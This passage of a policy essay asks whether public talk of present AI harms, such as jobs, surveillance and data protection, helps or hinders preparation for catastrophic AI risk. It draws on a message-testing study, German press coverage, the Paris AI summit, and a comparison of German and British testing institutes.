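Talk of nearer harms might help those who want people to prepare for catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, whereas extinction messages have not led to lasting public engagement. But concern about AI in general does not necessarily mean support for measures against loss of control. Someone who fears for her job, for example, may want retraining but have no interest in testing models for signs of resistance.

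German newspaper coverage before 2023 gives little support to the reverse claim, that talk of present harms draws attention away from extinction, because business news took up far more space than either subject. The study of weekly coverage needed to test the diversion claim would also test the reverse if researchers checked whether newspapers ran fewer articles on loss of control after a scandal over surveillance or discrimination.

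Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes that policymakers focused on safety at international meetings in 2023 and 2024 but moved away from existential risks at the Paris AI summit. Concern about present harms may not have been the reason, since governments were by then also preoccupied with growth and national security.

Germany looks like a better example, since the Ethics Council set superintelligence aside and the government decided on a testing institute much later than Britain did. Yet Britain kept the EU's data protection rules almost unchanged after Brexit and still set up its institute. If German concern about data delayed preparation for catastrophe, it must have done so through some difference between the two countries, such as the habits of their politicians or the advice they received.
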